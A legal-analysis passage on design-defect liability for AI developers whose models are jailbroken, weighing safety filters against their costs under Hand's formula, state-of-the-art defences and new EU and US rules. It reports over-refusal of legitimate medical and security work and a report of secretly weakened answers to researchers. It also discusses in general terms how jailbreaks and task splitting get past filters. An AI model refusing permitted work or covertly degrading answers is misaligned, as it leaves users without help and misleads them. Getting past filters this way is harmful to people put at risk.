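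The classifiers' coverage has gaps even within computer crime. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. They let through many lower-risk requests and are meant to allow plainly defensive ones, such as fixing known flaws. They do not cover most financial crimes, or fraud and scams that do not involve malware. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it does not consider others harmful. If the user in the running example had wanted help to swindle a pensioner, a claimant could not assume that the cybersecurity filter would have blocked the request.

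OpenAI's priorities are similar. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says each model's safeguards match its abilities. Astra's classifiers cover the same fields.

Violence and self-harm get a different kind of protection. OpenAI tests whether Astra itself recognizes signs of danger that emerge over a conversation, both with and without its notes from earlier conversations. For users under 18, OpenAI limits some sensitive content and applies stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a document on a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Google's published work on Gemini probes concentrated on cyberattacks.

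### Why a biological weapons filter may not transfer

A developer sued over a stabbing or a scam could argue that filters for biological weapons prove nothing about its own situation. The claimant would reply that the method is general. Anthropic can write a new constitution for another subject and train new filters from it, and has already done so for chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Sharma and colleagues present this flexibility as one of the method's main advantages. The training process does transfer, but its measured performance may not, for reasons largely unrelated to engineering skill.

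Requests about weapons of mass destruction are unusually easy to filter. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to purify a restricted chemical, so a filter can block nearly all such requests and inconvenience hardly anyone. The forbidden material is also distinctive, whereas a fraudulent email may read exactly like a real one, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the sender is telling the truth. Someone asking when a neighbor is usually at home could likewise be planning a burglary or a visit.

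Even within biology, filters block much more legitimate research when the boundary between harmful and harmless work is less clear. Researchers who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. When Anthropic extended its filters from obvious weapons questions to research that could serve either purpose, it began by blocking almost the whole subject. The 0.05% refusal rate is for a filter with a much narrower task.

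A filter's value also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues model a complex scientific process as a series of separate steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer past the filter at each one. If the attacker needs detailed answers at all ten steps of a process, the chance of getting them is about 0.6%. The filter would then be very valuable, even though it fails more often than it succeeds at each step. If the harm needs only one answer, the attacker's chance is 60%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the steps in a real process are neither independent nor equally hard, but the gap between 0.6% and 60% is large enough that the conclusion holds even if the estimates are quite imprecise.

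Testers in Anthropic's bounty program got several forbidden answers out of the prototype, but Anthropic could reasonably call it a success because nobody got them all. A person injured after a user obtained one of those answers would disagree.

Older research also suggests that a defence can be hard to build even when it covers only one subject. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried only to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb. Safety training and ordinary filters did not fully work, and a classifier that read the whole conversation did better but still failed in some cases. A claimant therefore has a much stronger case if an expert has tested the proposed filter on the kind of help the user actually received. Filters for weapons can show that a company knew how to build a filter, but the expert still has to measure what a filter for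 scams or stabbings would catch and what else it would block.

### What the impossibility results assume

Developers may also argue that theory rules out a reliable filter. Computer scientists have proved several such results, but each depends on assumptions that leave considerable room for better designs.

An early example is *LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, which showed that a filter cannot always determine whether an answer has a forbidden meaning. One reason is that an answer may be a computer program, and no general method can work out what every possible program will do. The paper also pointed out that a user may be able to assemble a forbidden result from permissible pieces. Both arguments concern a filter that must be right in every case. The second also assumes that the user can divide up the task and combine the pieces correctly, which many users cannot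 do, and that the service does not connect one request with the next.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a stronger result, that no efficient input filter works for some possible models. An attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from harmless ones. They also identified a setting in which filtering the output is infeasible. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard, and the input-filter result also requires the filter to have less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe by themselves.

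Commercial filters usually have less computing power than the models they protect, since otherwise they would cost too much, so that assumption is realistic. But developers can choose otherwise, and Anthropic's prototype used filters built from the same model that they guarded. The argument against external filters also does not apply to probes, which read the model's internal activity, though Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that attackers can fool some detectors of that type. The theorem establishes only that hard cases exist, not how often a person using an ordinary assistant could produce one.

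Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, and a proof about what is possible need not account for that loss. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, first normally and then under two attacks that had got past the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. A user without scientific training would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less, so developers should not rely on this effect.

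None of these theorems defeats a design claim based on a better filter rather than a perfect one. The test under the Restatement is whether the alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and a filter that lets through one jailbreak in 20 greatly reduces the risk compared with a model that lets through 17 in 20. The theorems do help a developer rebut an expert who claims that the proposed filter would have stopped every possible attempt. They help much less if the user in the running example copied a well-known jailbreak that an available filter already blocked.

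## Weighing a safer design against its costs

A filter can greatly reduce the risk of a jailbreak and still cost more than the expected harm it prevents. Under the risk-utility test, a developer has to adopt a safer design only if its added cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

### Learned Hand's formula

Lawyers usually trace this comparison to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when six broke loose. One, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether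 its owner should bear part of the loss.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that, in a harbor so busy with wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He also did not treat the burden as purely financial, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

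He also concluded that a bargee could not have stopped the barges breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him, but could have called for help afterwards. The barge owner therefore recovered in full for the propeller damage but bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Twerski and Henderson say they wrote section 2(b) of the Restatement to capture Hand's formula in plain words, with the alternative design as the precaution. For a filter, the comparison becomes:

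added cost of the filter < expected harm without it − expected harm with it

Twerski and Henderson call this a marginal analysis. An aggregative analysis would instead weigh the total harm done by a whole category of product against its total benefit. Under a marginal analysis, a developer cannot justify a missing filter by proving that its assistant is worth billions of dollars to the public, because the public would keep nearly all of that value with the filter installed. Likewise, a claimant cannot count harm that the filter would not have prevented.

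### A worked example

Suppose the assistant in the running example handles 1 billion conversations a year, and its developer spends $500 million a year on computing. All figures in the example are invented.

The proposed filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of conversations, or 1 million a year. If each wrongful block costs the user $1, that comes to $1 million. The filter also adds 2% to the computing bill, or $10 million, so its total cost is $11 million a year. Without it, the expected loss from jailbreaks is $40 million a year. The filter halves that loss, saving $20 million, so it is worth adopting. It would break even if it prevented only 27.5% of the loss.

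The same filter might not be worth adding to a service that already had a good one. If it cost another $11 million and halved the remaining $20 million loss, it would save only $10 million.

The result also depends on the value of a blocked answer. At $20 per wrongful block, the first filter costs $30 million and fails the test. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a jailbreak leads to a $1 trillion catastrophe would add $100 million of expected harm. If the filter halves this risk too, it is worth adopting again.

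| Scenario (all figures invented) | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Worth adopting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $11 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Second filter on top of the first | $11 million | $10 million | No |
| First filter, $20 per wrongful block | $30 million | $20 million | No |
| First filter, $20 per wrongful block, with the risk of catastrophe | $30 million | $70 million | Yes |

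### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

Recent tests suggest that wrongful blocks disproportionately affect people in a few fields, which makes an average of $1 per block harder to defend.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares Fable 5 with two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while none of the others refused more than 0.4%. Another set asked which rare diseases might explain a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of these 1,122 cases, and the other models refused none. The researchers reviewed refused cases from the largest group, and nearly all involved severe inherited metabolic disorders in children.

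When Fable 5 answered the licensing questions, it got 96.6% right, a score at least as high as the other models', so a lack of knowledge does not explain its refusals. Anthropic retuned its biology filter in August 2026, after these tests, so the refusal rates are probably lower now.

How much a refusal harms the user also depends on whether a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic says may happen with most blocked requests. Okonkwo and colleagues worked through the programming interface that businesses use to build their own software, and found no sign of a substitute answer in any of 1,945 refusals. A false alarm could therefore leave a doctor who uses a hospital's own software with no answer, while another doctor gets a slightly weaker one.

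In computer security, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending live systems in a national competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack. Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for everyone else. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. This result supports the case for vetted access, which does not depend on what users say about themselves in the conversation. The three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so 43.8% is not a good estimate of a current product's refusal rate for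 hardening requests.

Biology researchers face very different refusal rates depending on which model they use. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 research prompts, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. It also scored how well each model distinguished risky prompts from harmless ones using Youden's J, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. Grok 4.20 had the best score but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

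A high refusal rate is poor evidence of a safer design. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents, and found that they refused a substantial amount of routine work and missed many threats. *BioTIER* (2026), however, covered 52 models and concluded that more refusals in high-risk areas need not mean more refusals across the rest of biology. If so, a claimant can propose a more accurate filter instead of a stricter one, and the developer cannot assume that extra safety always makes the model less useful.

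An expert who counted only refusals would miss the harm done by secretly weakened answers. When Fable 5 launched, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately weakened some of the model's answers to AI researchers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a researcher may waste weeks relying on a weakened answer when an open refusal would have let them go elsewhere.

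### Pricing a blocked answer

Blocked answers have no market price, so any dollar value placed on one is an estimate of what the user lost. Most users may lose only the minute it takes to ask another chatbot, but a few may lose far more, and their losses can make up most of the average. If 95% of the wrongly blocked users in the example lost 25 cents each and the other 5% lost $400 each, the average would be just over $20. The filter would then fail the test, even though most of those users lost very little.

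The two sides in a lawsuit also have opposite reasons to distort the figure, and the blocked users are not in court to correct them. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a block was wrongful. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report (McPhillips, 2026), describes about 35 research efforts that Anthropic found worrying over 30 days. The people in its case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm. If the company can't tell even with its logs, jurors will struggle to decide whether such a block counts against the filter or in its favor.

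These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but jurors may not need one. On the original assumptions, the filter passes if the average wrongful block costs less than $10, and it is much easier to judge whether the true figure is above or below $10 than to estimate it from scratch. An expert can give jurors that threshold and show how it changes if the developer offers a fallback answer or exempts verified professionals. Some burdens may not need a dollar value, since Hand took account of the bargee's freedom without giving it one.

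### The Ford Pinto and the jury

Jurors may object to any weighing of a safer design against its costs, however carefully an expert does it. Lawyers who worry about this are usually thinking of the Ford Pinto.

In May 1972 a nearly new Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. Justice Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) says Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank failed at about 21 miles per hour. It also lists the cost of possible repairs, from $1.80 a car for cross-members to $9.95 for moving and shielding the tank. A $15.30 package of changes would have made the tank safe in a collision at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour.

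The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

By then the calculation was already notorious. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had reported that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, found that earlier changes would not be profitable. The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged this account in a 1991 article. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary, the cost-benefit memo dealt with rollovers in American cars generally, not with Pintos hit from behind. The appeal court relied on a different document, a 1971 report on how much Ford could save by postponing repairs, to show what the company's managers knew.

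Grimshaw is compatible with Hand's formula. The trial judge told jurors that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car, and a $15.30 repair to prevent people from burning to death might well have passed a fair cost-benefit test. The court punished Ford because its managers knew of a serious danger and put off a cheap repair to save money.

Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, is more pessimistic. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), he argues that juries punished carmakers for studying the trade-off between safety and cost at all, and that the companies stopped doing such studies in response. When General Motors investigated faulty ignition switches linked to 13 deaths, its 315-page report mentioned no safety studies of the switch.

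In an experiment described in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident, and varied the company's analysis from one version to another. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Participants imposed larger penalties when the company had used the higher value of life that government agencies use, apparently because the number gave them a higher starting point. But the experiment was about punishment, and jurors deciding whether a design is defective may be more willing to weigh its costs, particularly when a judge has instructed them to.

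In response to the moral objection that pricing a life is cold-blooded, *Corporate Risk Analysis* argues that jurors should judge the balance a company struck, not the fact that it did the calculation. This seems right, because a developer that sets a filter's threshold without calculation is still trading some people's safety against other people's convenience. But the balance depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Viscusi criticizes the carmakers for using the damages courts award, and prefers the "value of a statistical life", which is based on how much money people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job, they collectively receive $9.1 million for one expected death. That was the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2015, and Viscusi puts such estimates at roughly ten times a worker's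 lost earnings.

A tenfold difference in the value assigned to each death would reverse the result of the worked example. If the $40 million expected loss represents a little over four deaths at $9.1 million each, the filter is easily worth its $11 million cost. If the developer values the same deaths at a tenth of that, the expected loss is $4 million, the filter prevents only $2 million of it, and the developer can write a memo concluding that the filter was not worth its cost. A jury that saw the memo might well react as the Grimshaw jury did.

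Viscusi proposes legal protection so that carrying out a risk analysis does not by itself expose a company to punitive damages. Without that protection, a developer may be tempted to leave the numbers out of its files. That could hurt its defense in California, where it has to justify its design and would have no record of having weighed the risks beforehand. It probably also matters whose costs are in the memo. Jurors may accept that a developer rejected a filter because it would have cut doctors off from answers about sick children, but they are less likely to forgive one that rejected it to save 2% on computing.

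### Rare catastrophes

Anthropic accepted the false alarms from its first biology filter for Fable 5 because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Hand's formula can support that choice. With the example's 1 in 10,000 risk of a $1 trillion loss, the filter prevents $70 million of expected harm. Subtracting the $10 million computing bill leaves $60 million, enough to justify wrongly blocking 60 million conversations a year, or 6% of all traffic, at a cost of $1 each.

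Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability. Insurers can count car crashes, but there is no comparable record of pandemics caused with a chatbot's help. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and each wrongful block costs $20, the filter prevents $25 million of harm at a cost of $30 million, so it fails the cost-benefit test. The filter breaks even at about 1 in 83,000, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show whether the true probability is above or below that. An expert who is free to choose the probability can therefore largely determine the verdict.

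The calculation also assumes that the filter halves both ordinary harm and the chance of a catastrophe. This may overstate the filter's effect on catastrophes, since the few people capable of causing one may also be the best at getting past a filter, or may not need the assistant's help.

Leaving catastrophes out would be no more rigorous, because it amounts to assuming that their probability is zero. It is more honest to show jurors a range of probabilities and how effective the filter would have to be at each. For example, at 1 in 10,000 and $20 per wrongful block, the filter would need to reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, which jurors might find plausible without trusting any exact estimate. But a frightening outcome does not justify unlimited spending. Viscusi cites Justice Stephen Breyer's example of a rule that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years,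 or $250 million per life saved.

Any catastrophe a claimant cites in support of a filter must also be one that the filter guards against. The risk of a pandemic counts in favor of a biological weapons filter, but someone hurt in a stabbing cannot use that risk to justify a filter for questions about knives.

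## What "state of the art" means and when it protects a developer

A developer that loses the argument over costs can still reply that its safeguards were state of the art. Lawyers use the phrase in at least three senses:

- common practice, or what most companies in the industry do
- the best product that anyone sells
- the best technology that was feasible at the time, whether or not anyone sold it

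Suppose most developers rely on safety training alone to prevent fraud. One competitor also has a fraud filter, and a published paper shows how to build a better filter that nobody has installed. A developer with only safety training has followed common practice, but a claimant can point to both the competitor and the paper. If the developer copies the competitor's filter, the claimant can point only to the paper.

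### Common practice and the tugs without radios

Common practice is the weakest of these defences, largely because of a case about two tugboats. In March 1928, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each lost its last barge. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast two forecasts a day, but the tugs missed them because their only radios belonged to the masters and were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse.

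In the Second Circuit case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner could argue that it had done what nearly everyone did, because only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests", because all of it may have been slow to adopt a new device. An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave crews warnings they could not get any other way.

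The opinion is famous for saying that some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does. Hand didn't need that rule to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom, and he concluded that the companies without them had been "too slack". This narrower ruling is more useful to the victim in the running example, who does not have to argue that the whole industry was careless if even one developer had a suitable filter.

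The case concerned whether vessels were seaworthy, but courts have cited it in product cases, including Connecticut's Potter decision on hand tools. Common practice still counts as evidence. If several developers separately tested a stricter filter and rejected it because of over-refusal, jurors might reasonably trust their judgement. Jurors should give that judgement less weight if the companies merely copied one another, or if they were all avoiding a cost by leaving strangers with the risk.

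### States that give the argument special force

Most courts treat state of the art as evidence of whether a safer design was feasible. Some legislatures have made it a defense or a presumption in the maker's favor, though their standards differ.

| State | Effect of meeting the standard | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Defence | State of the art, which Iowa courts distinguish from custom |
| Nebraska | Defence | Best technology reasonably available |
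| Arizona | Defence | Knowledge that existed and was reasonably feasible to use |
| Colorado | Presumption of no defect | State of the art, as distinguished from industry standards |
| Indiana | Presumption of no defect | Generally recognized state of the art |
| Kentucky | Presumption of no defect | Prevailing standards or the state of the art |

New Jersey's defence for products with no practical alternative has a similar effect.

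These laws protect developers less than they appear to. Where the standard is the best feasible technology, a developer has to show that it could not reasonably have done better, which would usually defeat the claimant's alternative design anyway. Kentucky's law gives developers more protection because following the industry's prevailing standards is enough to raise the presumption.

A safety device can be feasible well before it is sold for a particular product. In Boatland of Houston v. Bailey (1980), a man fell from his bass boat, which circled back and killed him with its propeller. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the engine if the driver fell out. Racing boats had used such switches for decades, and an inventor testified that adapting one had required no technical breakthrough. The Texas Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the seller to show that the switches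 had not been available for bass boats at the time of sale, and upheld the verdict for the seller. The same evidence could have supported either side, since the switch was clearly possible but nobody had yet made it practical for fishermen.

### One developer's filter as evidence against another

If one developer runs a strong filter, its rivals can hardly argue that the technology does not exist. They can still argue that it would not have worked in their own products, but this argument is least convincing from a large rival. Anthropic has published its method, and its newer system adds little to computing costs, so a company of similar size could build something comparable. That company would need time to write its own rules, generate training data and test the result, so the published filter is better evidence of what it could have done six months later than of what it could have done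 the next day.

Small companies have a better argument about cost because much of it is fixed. If a filter cost $2 million to build and test (an invented figure), it would cost a fifth of a cent per user for a service with a billion users and $20 per user for one with 100,000. Jurors may properly consider cost per user when they weigh risks against benefits, but courts do not excuse a dangerous design because its maker is poor. A small company may be able to license a filter or leave out the riskiest abilities.

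The kind of harm matters most. Developers have concentrated their strongest filters on biology and cybersecurity, so a victim of misuse in those fields may be able to rely on common practice, a competitor's product and published research, while a victim of fraud may have only the research. In a fraud case, the biology and cybersecurity filters would resemble the switches on racing boats, and the victim's expert might need to build a working prototype to show that a fraud filter could be accurate enough for ordinary users.

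### Walters v. OpenAI

A 2025 Georgia defamation case shows what can happen when a plaintiff offers no alternative. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. When he gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online. After he tried again, it produced a summary falsely stating that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was untrue.

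Walters sued OpenAI, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes three grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted that he suffered no damage.

On fault, Georgia law compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher that had the skill and experience normal in its profession. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false answers. Goldman (2025) points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters did not try to rebut this evidence. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that Walters presented no testimony, documents or expert report showing negligence.

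Walters also did not identify a better procedure that OpenAI should have followed. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew that ChatGPT would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer that operated a language model would be liable for its errors no matter how much care it took.

Walters could have made a narrower argument. ChatGPT had just told Riehl that it could not open the link, so Walters might have proposed a check to stop it from summarizing a document it could not open. He could also have started from Volokh's suggestion that a program recheck any answer accusing someone of misconduct. Either proposal might have failed on cost or accuracy, but the court would have had an alternative to compare with OpenAI's design.

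Cason's reasoning about the release of ChatGPT applies well to design claims. A developer's knowledge that people can jailbreak its model does not make the design defective, just as OpenAI's knowledge of false answers did not make it negligent. The comparison with the rest of the industry applies less well. Georgia's defamation standard gives professional custom a weight that Hand refused to give it in the tug case, whereas a strict liability design claim concerns the product rather than the maker's effort. A company can lead its industry and still leave out an inexpensive filter. OpenAI's disclaimers helped it because Riehl had seen them, but an injured bystander would not have seen a developer's disclaimers. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

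AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the decision because it rewards developers for warning users and working to reduce errors. Goldman is more cautious, noting that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to. That is a good reason to compare specific designs and give little weight to a company's standing in its industry.

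### Later fixes as evidence

Any comparison with the state of the art needs a date. Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", although the barges had sunk in 1928. The four-year gap probably did not matter for tugs, since one company had already installed radios, but even a shorter gap could easily matter for a model. The computation needed to run Anthropic's filters fell steeply within about a year. If a court judges a hosted service as it stood on the day of the conversation, a developer's good reason for rejecting a filter may no longer hold a year later.

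Developers often close a gap soon after someone exploits it, and claimants want jurors to hear about the repair. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually bars them from using a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a design defect. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A judge can still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a filter was feasible, if the developer disputes that. A well-advised developer will therefore concede that the filter was feasible and argue only that it would have blocked too many legitimate requests.

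California law is more favorable to claimants. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminum gearbox and wanted to show that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. The state's supreme court allowed the evidence, holding that California's ban on evidence of later repairs did not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial.

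This reasoning suits hosted models. If a developer leaves a known jailbreak open, thousands of people may copy it, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it regardless of the rules of evidence. But developers update their safeguards constantly, and jurors may mistake this routine maintenance for an admission of fault. Some fixes are also blunt, like the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring access to Claude Fable 5. A judge could tell jurors that a later filter is evidence of what was possible but does not show that leaving it out was unreasonable.

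Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even when California law governs the claim, so a developer that moves a case from state to federal court may keep evidence of its later fixes from the jury. The Ault rule does not apply to negligence claims like K.G.M.'s, even in state court.

Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of a fix made before the injury. If a user obtains dangerous help on March 1, the developer installs a filter on March 10 and the user injures the victim on March 20, the rule does not bar evidence of the filter, although the developer can object that it proves little about March 1. Courts also generally allow evidence of changes by companies that are not being sued, since excluding it would not encourage the defendant to make repairs.

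### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over a network, so a hosted model should qualify. Its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A developer might argue that a harmful answer is information, so a claimant would do better to argue that the software that produced it was defective.

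Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative design. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A better product does not by itself make another product defective, so a rival's stronger filter is useful evidence but is not enough to prove a defect.

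The maker has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In Commission v United Kingdom (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording to mean the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's practice. The defence gives no obvious help to a maker that knew of a problem but could not cure it. Developers openly acknowledge that people can jailbreak their models, so they would probably need to persuade a court that each new jailbreak reveals a separate, undiscoverable defect, an argument that seems weak.

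Under the Directive, a maker that controls a product's updates after launch can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This fits hosted models better than a rule based only on the product's condition on the day of sale.

Once a claimant presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker can rebut either presumption. These rules could considerably help the victim in the running example.

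Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the Directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there would have to rely on existing law, because individuals generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as possible. An older service may also remain under the previous rules, but a major model upgrade could bring it under the new ones, because the preamble treats a substantial modification made through a software update as a new placing on the market.

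### The AI LEAD Act

Congress has not passed an equivalent law, but Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed one in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker.

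The design test in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* closely follows section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement. It also has an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this phrase. The bill has no separate state-of-the-art defence to design claims, and it mentions "then-existing scientific and technical knowledge" only in relation to warnings. Compliance with a safety regulation counts as evidence for the developer but does not rule out a defect. Violating a safety regulation establishes a defect for the risks that the regulation addresses.

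The bill does not make clear whether its alternative-design requirement applies to strict liability claims. It attaches the requirement to its claim for lack of reasonable care, then creates a separate strict liability claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". A claimant with no better design to offer would plead strict liability and argue that the requirement does not apply. The developer would reply that the requirement covers products that are "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", which sounds like strict liability. This question could decide the case if the user had found a jailbreak that no available safeguard could stop.

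The bill would preserve stronger state protections, so California claimants could probably still use the state's more favorable tests. But claims under the new federal law would go to federal court, where Rule 407 would usually exclude the evidence of later fixes that Ault allows. The bill would also apply to harm before enactment if the lawsuit began afterwards.

Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined the bill's sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, which lists no roll-call votes on it. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025.

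Newer federal proposals include Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help someone injured without ever using the assistant. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

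In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Its effect on lawsuits would depend heavily on whether "AI laws" included ordinary tort law.

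### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 model bill for state legislatures is tougher on developers. Courts would consider the state of the art, but a developer could follow it and still have a defective product if the product's safeguards, testing or human controls fell short of the bill's standards. Following a regulation or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim either.

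The bill does not define "state of the art". If the phrase means common practice, the provision does little more than apply the tug case to AI. If it means the best feasible technology, a developer could do everything possible and still be liable. A court could avoid that result by relying on the bill's repeated use of "reasonable". Safeguards need only be "reasonably robust", and it is hard to call a safeguard unreasonable for lacking robustness that nobody could achieve. A legislature that adopted the bill should define the term.

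The bill's six-year record-keeping rule could help claimants more than its liability standard does. The rule covers test results, logs, and decisions to release a model despite known risks. The EU's presumption against a maker that withholds evidence is stronger than the bill's, because it covers the defect itself and not just the factors that the missing records concern. However, the Directive does not set a general retention period for test results and logs.

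The six years run from a model's deployment or release. If a user of a long-running service obtained dangerous help near the end of the sixth year, the developer could delete the logs soon afterwards, possibly before anyone sued. Counting from the conversation would fix this, but the developer would then hold private conversations for longer. A legislature could require developers to keep full logs only for flagged accounts and limit who may see them.

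### State laws and safe harbours

The main state laws on AI safety do not settle what a reasonably designed safeguard is. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not make following a framework a defence to an injury claim. AB 316, another California law from that year, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

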